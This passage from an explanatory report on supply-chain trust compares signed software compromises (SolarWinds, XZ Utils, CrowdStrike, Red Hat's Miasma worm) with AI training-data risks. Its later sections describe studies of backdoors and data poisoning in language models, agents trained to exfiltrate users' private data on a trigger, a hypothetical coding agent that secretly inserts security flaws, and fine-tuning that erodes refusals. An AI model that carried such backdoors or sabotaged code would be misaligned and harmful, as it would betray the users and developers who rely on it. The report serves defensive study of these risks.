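The program from the first step will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, the two should behave identically and produce the same output in the second step. If Thompson's alterations are present, the comparison exposes them. The suspect compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. The trusted compiler must translate the source correctly and contain nothing that would interfere with the test. It can be slow and limited, since it has only one program to compile.

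Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, and it detected the one that had been deliberately corrupted. The widely used compiler GCC failed to match at first, but only because its build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Finding the cause took a long time, but the files matched exactly once Wheeler corrected the process.

A match in diverse double-compiling shows only that the source code accurately describes the program, so someone still has to read the source for harmful instructions. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a Microsoft development tool that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler's method would not normally detect such a change.

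### Models trained on other models' output

Developers often train one model on text written by another, as the Apertus team did with worked solutions to mathematics problems. A trait can pass from the older model to the newer one through text that looks harmless to a reviewer, as in subliminal learning. The newer model keeps what it learned even after its developer stops using the older one. In some respects this resembles Thompson's compiler, which kept its flaw after he had deleted the code for it.

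Wheeler's method has no direct equivalent for models. It works because source code specifies what a compiler should do, so two faithful builds must give the same output. Two teacher models have no such shared specification, and they answer the same prompts differently. Models trained on their answers will end up with different weights even if both teachers are harmless, so a mismatch would not reveal whether either teacher is harmful.

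A developer could instead repeat a training run with the same teacher, data and settings, and compare the two checkpoints. Training is often non-deterministic, so an exact match would require close control of the software and hardware. A match would be good evidence that the checkpoint came from the recorded inputs and had not been swapped for another. But a model trained on a harmful batch would also pass, just as Wheeler notes that a corrupted compiler can pass when its makers simply repeat the original build. Reading the source would not then show whether the model was harmful, because a model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and recipe, which do not specify how it will behave.

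The flaw in Thompson's compiler also copied itself exactly, because he designed it to, whereas a model picks up traits by statistical learning, which may be incomplete and unintended. A developer can avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. This is probably the closest equivalent to Wheeler's second compiler, but the student can still learn errors or bad advice that the teacher writes openly in its answers.

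## Signed software updates that did harm, and what signatures prove

Thompson altered his compiler as a demonstration. Since then, suppliers have delivered harmful files to customers through their normal release procedures. In each of the four cases below, customers were entitled to install the software and got it from the right supplier.

### SolarWinds Orion, 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intruders had no right to change Orion, but their code reached customers in updates that SolarWinds had the right to issue. It therefore arrived as an approved change, as the malicious extension did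 in the Cursor attack.

According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, the intruders placed their malware in the build environment, where SolarWinds turned source code into the finished program. SC Media reports that when a build of Orion began, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. (In ordinary software, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system.) Reviewing the original file beforehand would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the finished program, and the signature was valid because the company had issued the program and nobody had altered it since. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the intruders did a trial run with test code in an October 2019 update and inserted the backdoor in February 2020. Customers began to receive it in March.

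GAO reports that SolarWinds estimated nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and that the intruders then spied on a smaller group of valuable targets. According to CyberScoop, the victims were nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies.

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, exposed the operation. In November 2020 it followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told The Record that investigators realized someone had bypassed the company's two-factor authentication and traced the intrusion to a SolarWinds server. SolarWinds had missed two earlier chances to discover the campaign, when two customers contacted its support staff about problems that, in hindsight, seem to have been part of it.

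### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. On Debian and several other versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins over SSH indirectly loads the XZ Utils library. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had become a maintainer after a long period of ordinary work, and so had the right to publish new versions. Version 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, both contained malicious code, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

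The usual checks did not reveal the malicious code. Liguori (2024) concluded on a security mailing list the day the news broke that the culprit clearly had access to the project's signing key. Reading the public source code did not help much either, because part of the malicious code was only in the release archives, the packaged files that Linux distributions download.

The code interfered with how the SSH program checks a user's key. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought it likely that this would let an attacker get in or run commands remotely. The harm was limited because few distributions had adopted the new versions, most of them only in pre-release editions.

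Andres Freund, a software engineer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because his logins had become slow. A rejected login attempt took 0.807 seconds with the new library, up from 0.299 seconds. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for mistakes in how programs use memory. The committer had already tried to work around those errors in version 5.6.1.

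Freund thought a break-in to the committer's computer was the less likely explanation, because the committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. If Freund was right, XZ is the clearest example here of deliberate harm through an approved change, because the person who made the change had every permission it required.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of attack. Between full releases of the sensor, the company sends small files that describe new attack techniques to look for. On 19 July 2024 it released one of these files "as part of regular operations", according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). No attacker was involved, and the staff who released the file were authorized to do so.

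CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule that the company had introduced in February. The rule type's written definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. For months this caused no problems, because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the rules in the July file required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read the 21st input, went past the end of the 20-item list, and crashed Windows.

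CrowdStrike checked content as well as permissions. A program called the Content Validator compared the new rules with the written definition, but the definition contained the mistake. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input. Each sensor release also went through a Microsoft certification programme, which tested it with the detection files available at the time. The July file came later and did not need a new certificate because it was configuration data, not code.

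The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, so nobody had to search for the problem. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online by 29 July. The company corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the list's length before reading from it, and began releasing such files in stages.

### Red Hat and the Miasma worm, 2026

On 1 June 2026, attackers used a compromised account on GitHub, a service that hosts source code, to push unauthorized changes to the software company Red Hat's repositories. They put malicious code into packages that Red Hat distributes through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). As with SolarWinds, the change was unauthorized at the supplier but was distributed through the supplier's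 authorized channel.

The malicious packages had genuine signed records of their origin, because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's legitimate release system. An early analysis, BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), found that the packages had passed every trust control on the way to the registry. Mandatory review still protected Red Hat's main branch, the official version of the code, but the attackers published from temporary branches. The signed records correctly named those branches, but nobody had set up a check that required a release branch.

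Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 affected versions of 32 packages. Installing one started a worm called Miasma, which stole passwords and keys for cloud services and used them to spread to other packages. BoostSecurity credits the security company StepSecurity with disclosing the attack and found that the compromised account remained active for about nine and a half hours. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said it had published no release of the affected web console during that time.

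Microsoft itself became a victim within days. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, including one for fine-tuning language models, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*. The worm ran when a developer copied an infected repository and opened it in an AI coding agent. GitHub reportedly contained the attack within 105 seconds. Microsoft notified a "small number" of customers who might have downloaded the affected tools, according to ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of the repositories had also been at the centre of a compromise in May, and that the researcher Paul McCarty suspects the attackers never fully lost their access.

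### How people found the harm

| Case | Harmful release | Discovery | What drew attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | November to December 2020 | An odd phone registration at a customer |
| XZ Utils | Late February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | Slow logins and memory errors |
| CrowdStrike | 19 July 2024 | The same day | Computers crashed |
| Red Hat | 1 June 2026 | The same day | A security company's disclosure |

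No permission or signature check on the software exposed any of the four cases. Two of them, XZ and CrowdStrike, were discovered because the software behaved oddly. SolarWinds comes closest to a success for access control, because the first clue was an unusual event in a customer's login system. But that clue came nine months after the backdoor reached Orion, and it concerned what the intruders did once they were inside.

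These four cases cannot show how often access control works, because attempts that a permission check blocks rarely become famous. They do suggest that harmful updates are discovered sooner when their effects are easier to notice. A crash is obvious at once, whereas FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor only by investigating its own breach. Freund noticed a half-second delay that a less curious engineer might have ignored.

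### What a build record establishes

Hashes and signatures show that a file is the one its issuer signed. They say little about what happened before the signing, which is when the SolarWinds intruders did their work. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that tries to cover this earlier stage. It asks for a record of how each package was built, and sets three levels for how far users can trust that record:

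- **Level 1:** The record exists, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service produces and signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach, which guards against tampering during the build.

A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a collection of tools for building web applications, shows why the difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters. Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). News reports said the packages had valid Level 3 records. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the build service met only Level 2, and that a properly isolated service would have prevented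 this attack.

Even a Level 3 record shows only what happened, according to SLSA, and users need a separate policy to decide whether that was acceptable. TanStack's records correctly named the expected repository and release procedure. A more useful clue was that both runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, because one of TanStack's tests had detected a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

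The specification also excludes code quality and suppliers who deliberately produce malicious software. A Level 3 record for CrowdStrike's July file would have been accurate even though the file was faulty. Building XZ directly from the public repository might have left out the code that was only in the archives, but a maintainer could have put that code in the repository too. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a change went through the required review, which may help against a lone insider. For example, a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap used legitimate repository access to redirect money to himself, and SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught this.

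Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the program on separate machines and compare the result with the official release. If Orion's build had been reproducible, a rebuild from its clean source would have differed from the version SolarWinds shipped. CrowdStrike's file would have passed the same test, because a rebuild would have reproduced the mistake.

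### Signing a checkpoint

Developers can sign models in much the same way as software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for this that works with Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore links each signature to an account, such as a developer's or a build service's, and records it in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes, usually split over several files. The signing tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes with the file names, and signs the list. The server that will run the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

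The server loads a checkpoint only if the signature is valid and the checkpoint's hash matches the hash of the one the developer signed. If an intruder swaps one file or changes a single weight, the hashes will differ and the server will not load the model. This protection is valuable because a person could not find one altered weight among 8 billion by looking.

Suppose nobody alters the files, but the model learned something harmful from the vendor's batch of 52,000 examples. The harm is already in *w* when the developer signs it. The server receives that same checkpoint, so *w*′ = *w*, the hashes agree, and the model goes into service. A signature would be just as valid on the Apertus team's discarded first run, or on a release with the faulty text-generation setting that an outside tester found.

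If someone swaps the checkpoint after training but before the developer signs it, the signature will be valid for the wrong model, much as SolarWinds's signature was valid for the update containing the backdoor. A developer can reduce this risk by signing the data, the code and every intermediate checkpoint as soon as each one exists.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. The AI version also lists the base model, the datasets and their versions, and often their licences and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for these lists, now have fields for models and datasets. SLSA compares such a list to the ingredients on a food label, and its own build records to the hygiene rules that make the label believable.

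A complete list of a model's components, or bill of materials, lets developers check whether they used one that was later found to be harmful, though it cannot show that every component is safe. For example, developers with such a list could do this for the Nvidia safety dataset in which the Apertus team found harmful answers. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 names none of its private data suppliers, so a customer who heard that a vendor had delivered bad data could not use the summary to check whether Claude was affected.

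Organizations that build on other people's models have the most to gain from these lists. Modern AI development depends on public data and pretrained models that no single organization can fully vet, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They recommend provenance checks on models, but only alongside careful data sourcing, filtering while the model runs and continuous monitoring.

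### Why a training run is hard to repeat

An outsider who repeats an honest training run from the recorded data may still not get matching weights.

One reason is rounding. Computers store most weights with only a few significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Training splits large sums across many chips, and the order may depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and which chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow.

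Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A developer can record the seeds that generate these numbers. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model trains on its own answers, and a rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of an answer.

The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. Rebuilding a program takes little enough that volunteers do it, but repeating the first Apertus pretraining would mean processing 15 trillion tokens again. The outsider would also need the exact data, which the developer may not be allowed to share.

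Researchers have therefore looked for ways to verify training without repeating all of it. In one approach, called proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and accepts small differences as rounding error.

This check is more likely to detect falsification when more of the run has been falsified. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 20 of them. If 50 intervals do not match the record, the verifier has about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one interval is false, the chance is 2 per cent. The allowance for rounding also leaves some room for small deliberate changes.

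Another approach uses cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing the data. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training step it covers, so these proofs are difficult to use on large models.

Passing either check would be useful evidence against a secret extra dataset or a swapped checkpoint, two of the changes that worry Banerjee and Aarne. It would not be evidence against the vendor's batch, and neither would an exact repeat of the run.

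### Tracing and recall

Good records are most useful after someone has found a problem. npm has deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but Sigstore's public log still records the branch and commit behind them. BoostSecurity used these to reconstruct the attack. Investigators could also publish the exact version numbers so other companies could search their systems for them.

A developer who learned that the vendor's batch was harmful could use its hash in the same way. From the training records, the developer could find every checkpoint trained on the batch, every compressed or fine-tuned version of those checkpoints, and any later model trained on their output. The developer could also find the last checkpoint from before the batch arrived and start again from there. Without such records, the developer might have to distrust every model trained since the vendor's first delivery.

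In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a company discovers that its coding agent has been inserting security flaws into customers' software for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the rest, so governments and businesses have to rewrite everything they updated during that time. A record of which model wrote which code would not have prevented the flaws, but it would have let them keep the code that other models or people had written.

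Recall has limits even with perfect records. Removing Red Hat's packages from npm did not remove the malicious code that the attackers had left on other branches of its repositories. A company can withdraw a model from its own service within minutes, but it cannot take back weights that other people have downloaded. It can only publish the hashes of the bad files and hope that those people check their copies.

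## Approved data that makes a model worse

Training records help a developer trace a bad batch of data once someone has noticed the problem. Noticing it is often the hard part, because a small fraction of a batch can make the model worse even when the rest is what the developer ordered.

### What a buyer usually checks

A developer that buys 52,000 fine-tuning examples can check the delivery against the contract, confirm that every example has the right format, and ask reviewers to grade the work. Suppose the reviewers grade every example from 1 to 5. If 51,750 examples average 4.5 and the other 250 get a 1, the batch still averages 4.48, which would probably satisfy the contract. The reviewers may also fail to recognize the 250 as bad if each one looks like a normal answer to a normal request.

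The developer may also train a trial model on the batch and run benchmarks, as the Apertus team did with new text sources. But a benchmark score is an average too, so it may not change if the harm appears only in one kind of conversation or only after a trigger.

### Careless supply

Data poisoning is deliberate, but a supplier can also deliver harmful data through carelessness. Annotators may paste in a chatbot's output instead of writing their own answers, or attach the wrong labels. A dataset may contain false claims, or material the developer is not legally allowed to hold, such as leaked medical records.

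Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts, in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what internal Scale AI documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT. The magazine *Inc.* reported this in June 2025, based on those documents and interviews with former contractors, and Landymore summarizes its investigation in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

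A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that some projects required particular degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were too few staff to track down spammers. Many spammers still got paid. Scale AI advised supervisors to run contributors' work through a tool for detecting ChatGPT text because so much of it came from chatbots.

Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson said the company had safeguards to find and remove spam before anything went to customers, so it is unclear how much reached Google. Any spam that reached Google's models would probably count as a harmful approved change, because the contributors had genuine accounts and assignments, and Google presumably would not have knowingly paid for spam.

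Unreliable annotation is common elsewhere too. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which found that 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. The study appeared in a political science journal, so the rate may differ for AI training data.

Careless errors tend to vary, so they often make a model slightly worse at everything, and a review of average quality has some chance of catching them. Poisoned examples, by contrast, all train the model toward the same behaviour. Careless errors can also be consistent, for instance when a whole team misreads the same labelling instruction. Fine-tuning on even a narrow set of flawed examples can sometimes cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

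### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens, for example, would have to supply 260 million tokens. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The figure of 250 documents in Banerjee and Aarne's filter arithmetic comes from this experiment. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a given amount of computing, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount.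 The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. These documents paired a trigger with gibberish, so a model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

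The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Souly and colleagues put the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, compared with the 287,000 that Banerjee and Aarne used. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. One possible reason the extra clean data did not weaken the attack is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

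In a second experiment, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

In the experiment closest to a vendor's batch, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model from Meta to plant a backdoor, which made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the poisoned model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model. The result suggests that a developer can't make a small vendor's data safe by mixing it with much more data from other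 sources.

The pretraining results are harder to apply to a commercial model. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. A more complicated one, such as sabotaging only certain kinds of software, may need more examples. The team also did not put its pretrained models through realistic safety training, which might remove the backdoor. The model in Banerjee and Aarne's example has 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

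Souly and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could already put documents into the training data. They note that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say the practical feasibility of this is "less well studied".

### False claims in a training corpus

False information in training data can do harm without a trigger. In a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation written by AI to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same.

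The researchers also developed a way to screen a model's answers by comparing them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about four in five warnings were correct.

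A screen like this could protect patients even if nobody knew where the false information came from. But because it checks the model's output rather than its training data, a developer could not use it to identify which supplier to drop. It also needs a reliable database of facts, which exists for drug interactions but not for most of what people ask a chatbot about.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's note on the study, makes clear that the attack was simulated. The researchers put the misinformation into the dataset themselves, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could do the same. The percentage may also be misleading for larger datasets. In the 15 trillion tokens that Apertus first trained on, 0.001 per cent would be 150 million tokens. A smaller amount might be enough if false claims work like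 the backdoors in the Souly experiments. But a larger dataset also contains more true statements about the subject, which may counteract the false ones.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages would reach a pretraining dataset. Pliny used a similar route with public code repositories.

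The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

1. **The page has comments.** The team found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl.
2. **The comment survives text extraction.** When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments remained.
3. **The page passes the filters.** Basic rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the remaining pages. A language filter passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, so about 5.5 per cent got through all three.

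The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which is a lot for a person but not for an automated spam campaign. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that the filters were removing weak pages generally, not recognizing the inserted text. The same method ruled out automated advertisements as a route, because their text did not appear in the extracted pages.

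The real figure could be lower. The team inserted its comments into stored copies of pages to avoid harming real websites, and many sites may have spam protection that would have blocked the comments. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, from the open dataset Dolma 3, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

To test whether such text would affect a model, the team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data that included claims favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model preferred the favoured name in 52.5 per cent of tests when trained without the claims, 63.7 per cent when they made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, and 71.5 per cent when they made up 0.1 per cent.

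These results hint that the amount of false text matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight. The smallest model, with claims at 0.01 per cent, therefore trained on about 260,000 tokens of them, and a model with 709 million weights trained on about 284,000 at 0.001 per cent. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, despite the tenfold difference in share. Other pairs match less well. For instance, about 600,000 tokens shifted a 150-million-weight model by 16 points, while about 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-weight model by 11.2.

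Most of the effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. This is reassuring about crude claims in web text, at least for small models, but less so about a vendor's fine-tuning data, because less training comes afterwards to weaken the effect.

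### Poisoned training data for agents

Developers often train an agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of what another agent or a person saw and did. An agent trained on poisoned traces can learn to take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways such a lesson could reach a developer. A vendor could include poisoned traces in a dataset. Someone could publish a base model that already has a backdoor, and the developer could then fine-tune that model on clean data. Or the developer could collect its own traces using a stronger "teacher" agent, which encounters planted instructions on a website or in a tool and follows them. In the third case, only the developer's own staff change the dataset.

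In each case, the backdoor made the agent send private information, such as a user's personal details, to an outside server. The researchers tested agents that used software tools for customer service and agents that browsed the web. The table gives the share of tasks in which the trained agent sent the information when the trigger was present.

| Source of the harm | Tool-using agent | Web agent |
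|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces in a dataset | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples |
| Base model with a backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | More than 90% | 100% |
| Planted instructions during data collection | 100% with 200 poisoned traces | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned samples |

The tool-using agent's dataset had about 4,000 clean traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect. With 80, the attack worked in only 1 per cent of tasks, but with 100 it worked almost every time. A developer could therefore test a small delivery of data, find nothing wrong, and get a very different result from a slightly larger delivery.

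The poisoned data also made the agents better at ordinary tasks. In the data-collection test, fine-tuning raised the tool-using agent's task success rate from 22.6 to 43.8 per cent, so a buyer who judged the data by that result would have thought it was good. The screening models the researchers tried missed enough poisoned examples for the attack to still work.

Some of the agents were already vulnerable, and fine-tuning on the poisoned traces made them much more so. Before this fine-tuning, the planted instructions worked on the tool-using agent 17 per cent of the time and on the web agent 41 per cent.

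The base-model result seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that later training removed most of the poison's effect, but differences between the experiments may explain this. Boisvert and colleagues started with heavily poisoned models, with a poisoned share of 50 per cent for the tool-using agent and 25 per cent for the web agent. Their clean data was not safety training. It taught the agents more tasks but did not show them how to behave when the trigger appeared, whereas instruction-following data may directly affect how a model compares two companies. Souly and colleagues describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive.

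The largest model in the agent experiments had 32 billion weights, and the attacker had to know which tools and actions the agent would use. A contracted vendor could easily learn this, because the developer has to specify the format of the traces it wants to buy. Planted instructions are less reliable, since a teacher agent that ignored them more often would produce fewer poisoned traces. A developer could block this theft by restricting which servers the agent can contact, but the researchers note that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can also cause coding agents to run malicious code.

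### Incidents at data vendors

A security lapse at a data vendor can expose data without corrupting it. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Some of the files were also editable, so an outsider might have been able to change instructions or other project material, but Ticong does not report that anyone did.

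Hershkovitz lists malicious annotators and compromised vendors among the ways to poison a model, but none of his four main examples involves a contracted vendor. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to misbehave in 2016. The others are a Russian-linked network of websites, a study that altered data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the manipulation of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION. Neither Landymore nor Ticong describes deliberate poisoning at Scale AI. The Bulba Experts spammers seem to have wanted easy money, not to change what Google's models would do.

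The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that vendors have not poisoned any models. Banerjee argues that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to admit they were sabotaged. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoors are also hard to detect. Outsiders could download and examine the malicious Red Hat packages, but usually only the vendor and the developer can see a private batch of training data.

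The lack of publicly known cases is reassuring only to the extent that a case would be likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a vendor has poisoned a major model. If such a case had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. If that chance were only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the second assumption seems closer to the truth for a carefully designed backdoor.

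The lack of reported cases is more informative about crude or widespread poisoning, because data vendors employ large numbers of people and, as the Scale AI documents show, internal problems can reach the press. Journalists learned about the spam because many contributors produced it and many supervisors had to deal with it. Far fewer people would notice a single annotator who added a hundred poisoned examples to otherwise good work.

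## Approved fine-tuning with unintended effects

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even when every training example is what the developer asked for and nobody intends harm. A team may want to teach a model one task, such as answering tax questions, but the training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

### Why a narrow task has wide effects

Let *θ* be the model's weights before fine-tuning. The training program looks for a change Δ*θ* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

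−Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

Here *u*ᵢ is the request in example *i*, *a*ᵢ is the answer the developer wants, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. The sum covers only the training examples, but the finished model uses *θ* + Δ*θ* to answer every request.

A toy model with two weights shows how training on one task can affect answers to unrelated questions. Suppose the log-probability of a good tax answer rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. A training step of size 0.1 on that answer then adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second. Suppose also that the log-probability of a harmful answer to an unrelated question rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The step raises this log-probability by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, although no training example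 involved that question. With other numbers, the step could make the harmful answer less likely or leave its probability unchanged.

Real models seem to behave similarly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts in activations on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test prompts.

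### Weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama-2 chat model from Meta on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets of ordinary instructions. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table gives the share that received a 5.

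| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Anyone approving these runs would have seen a well-known dataset with an ordinary purpose. Sending the 330 requests before and after training was enough to reveal the harm, but repairing it was harder. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

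The weakness has persisted in newer models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful requests a model complied with from almost zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent, so a test of general ability would have given little warning. The damage was comparable whether the examples were those whose training signal conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least, or a random sample. Developers therefore can't rely on removing the few unusual examples that some earlier researchers had blamed.

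Their explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request but no longer responds by refusing. This would explain why a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals in their experiments, a more hopeful result than Qi and colleagues had with Alpaca.

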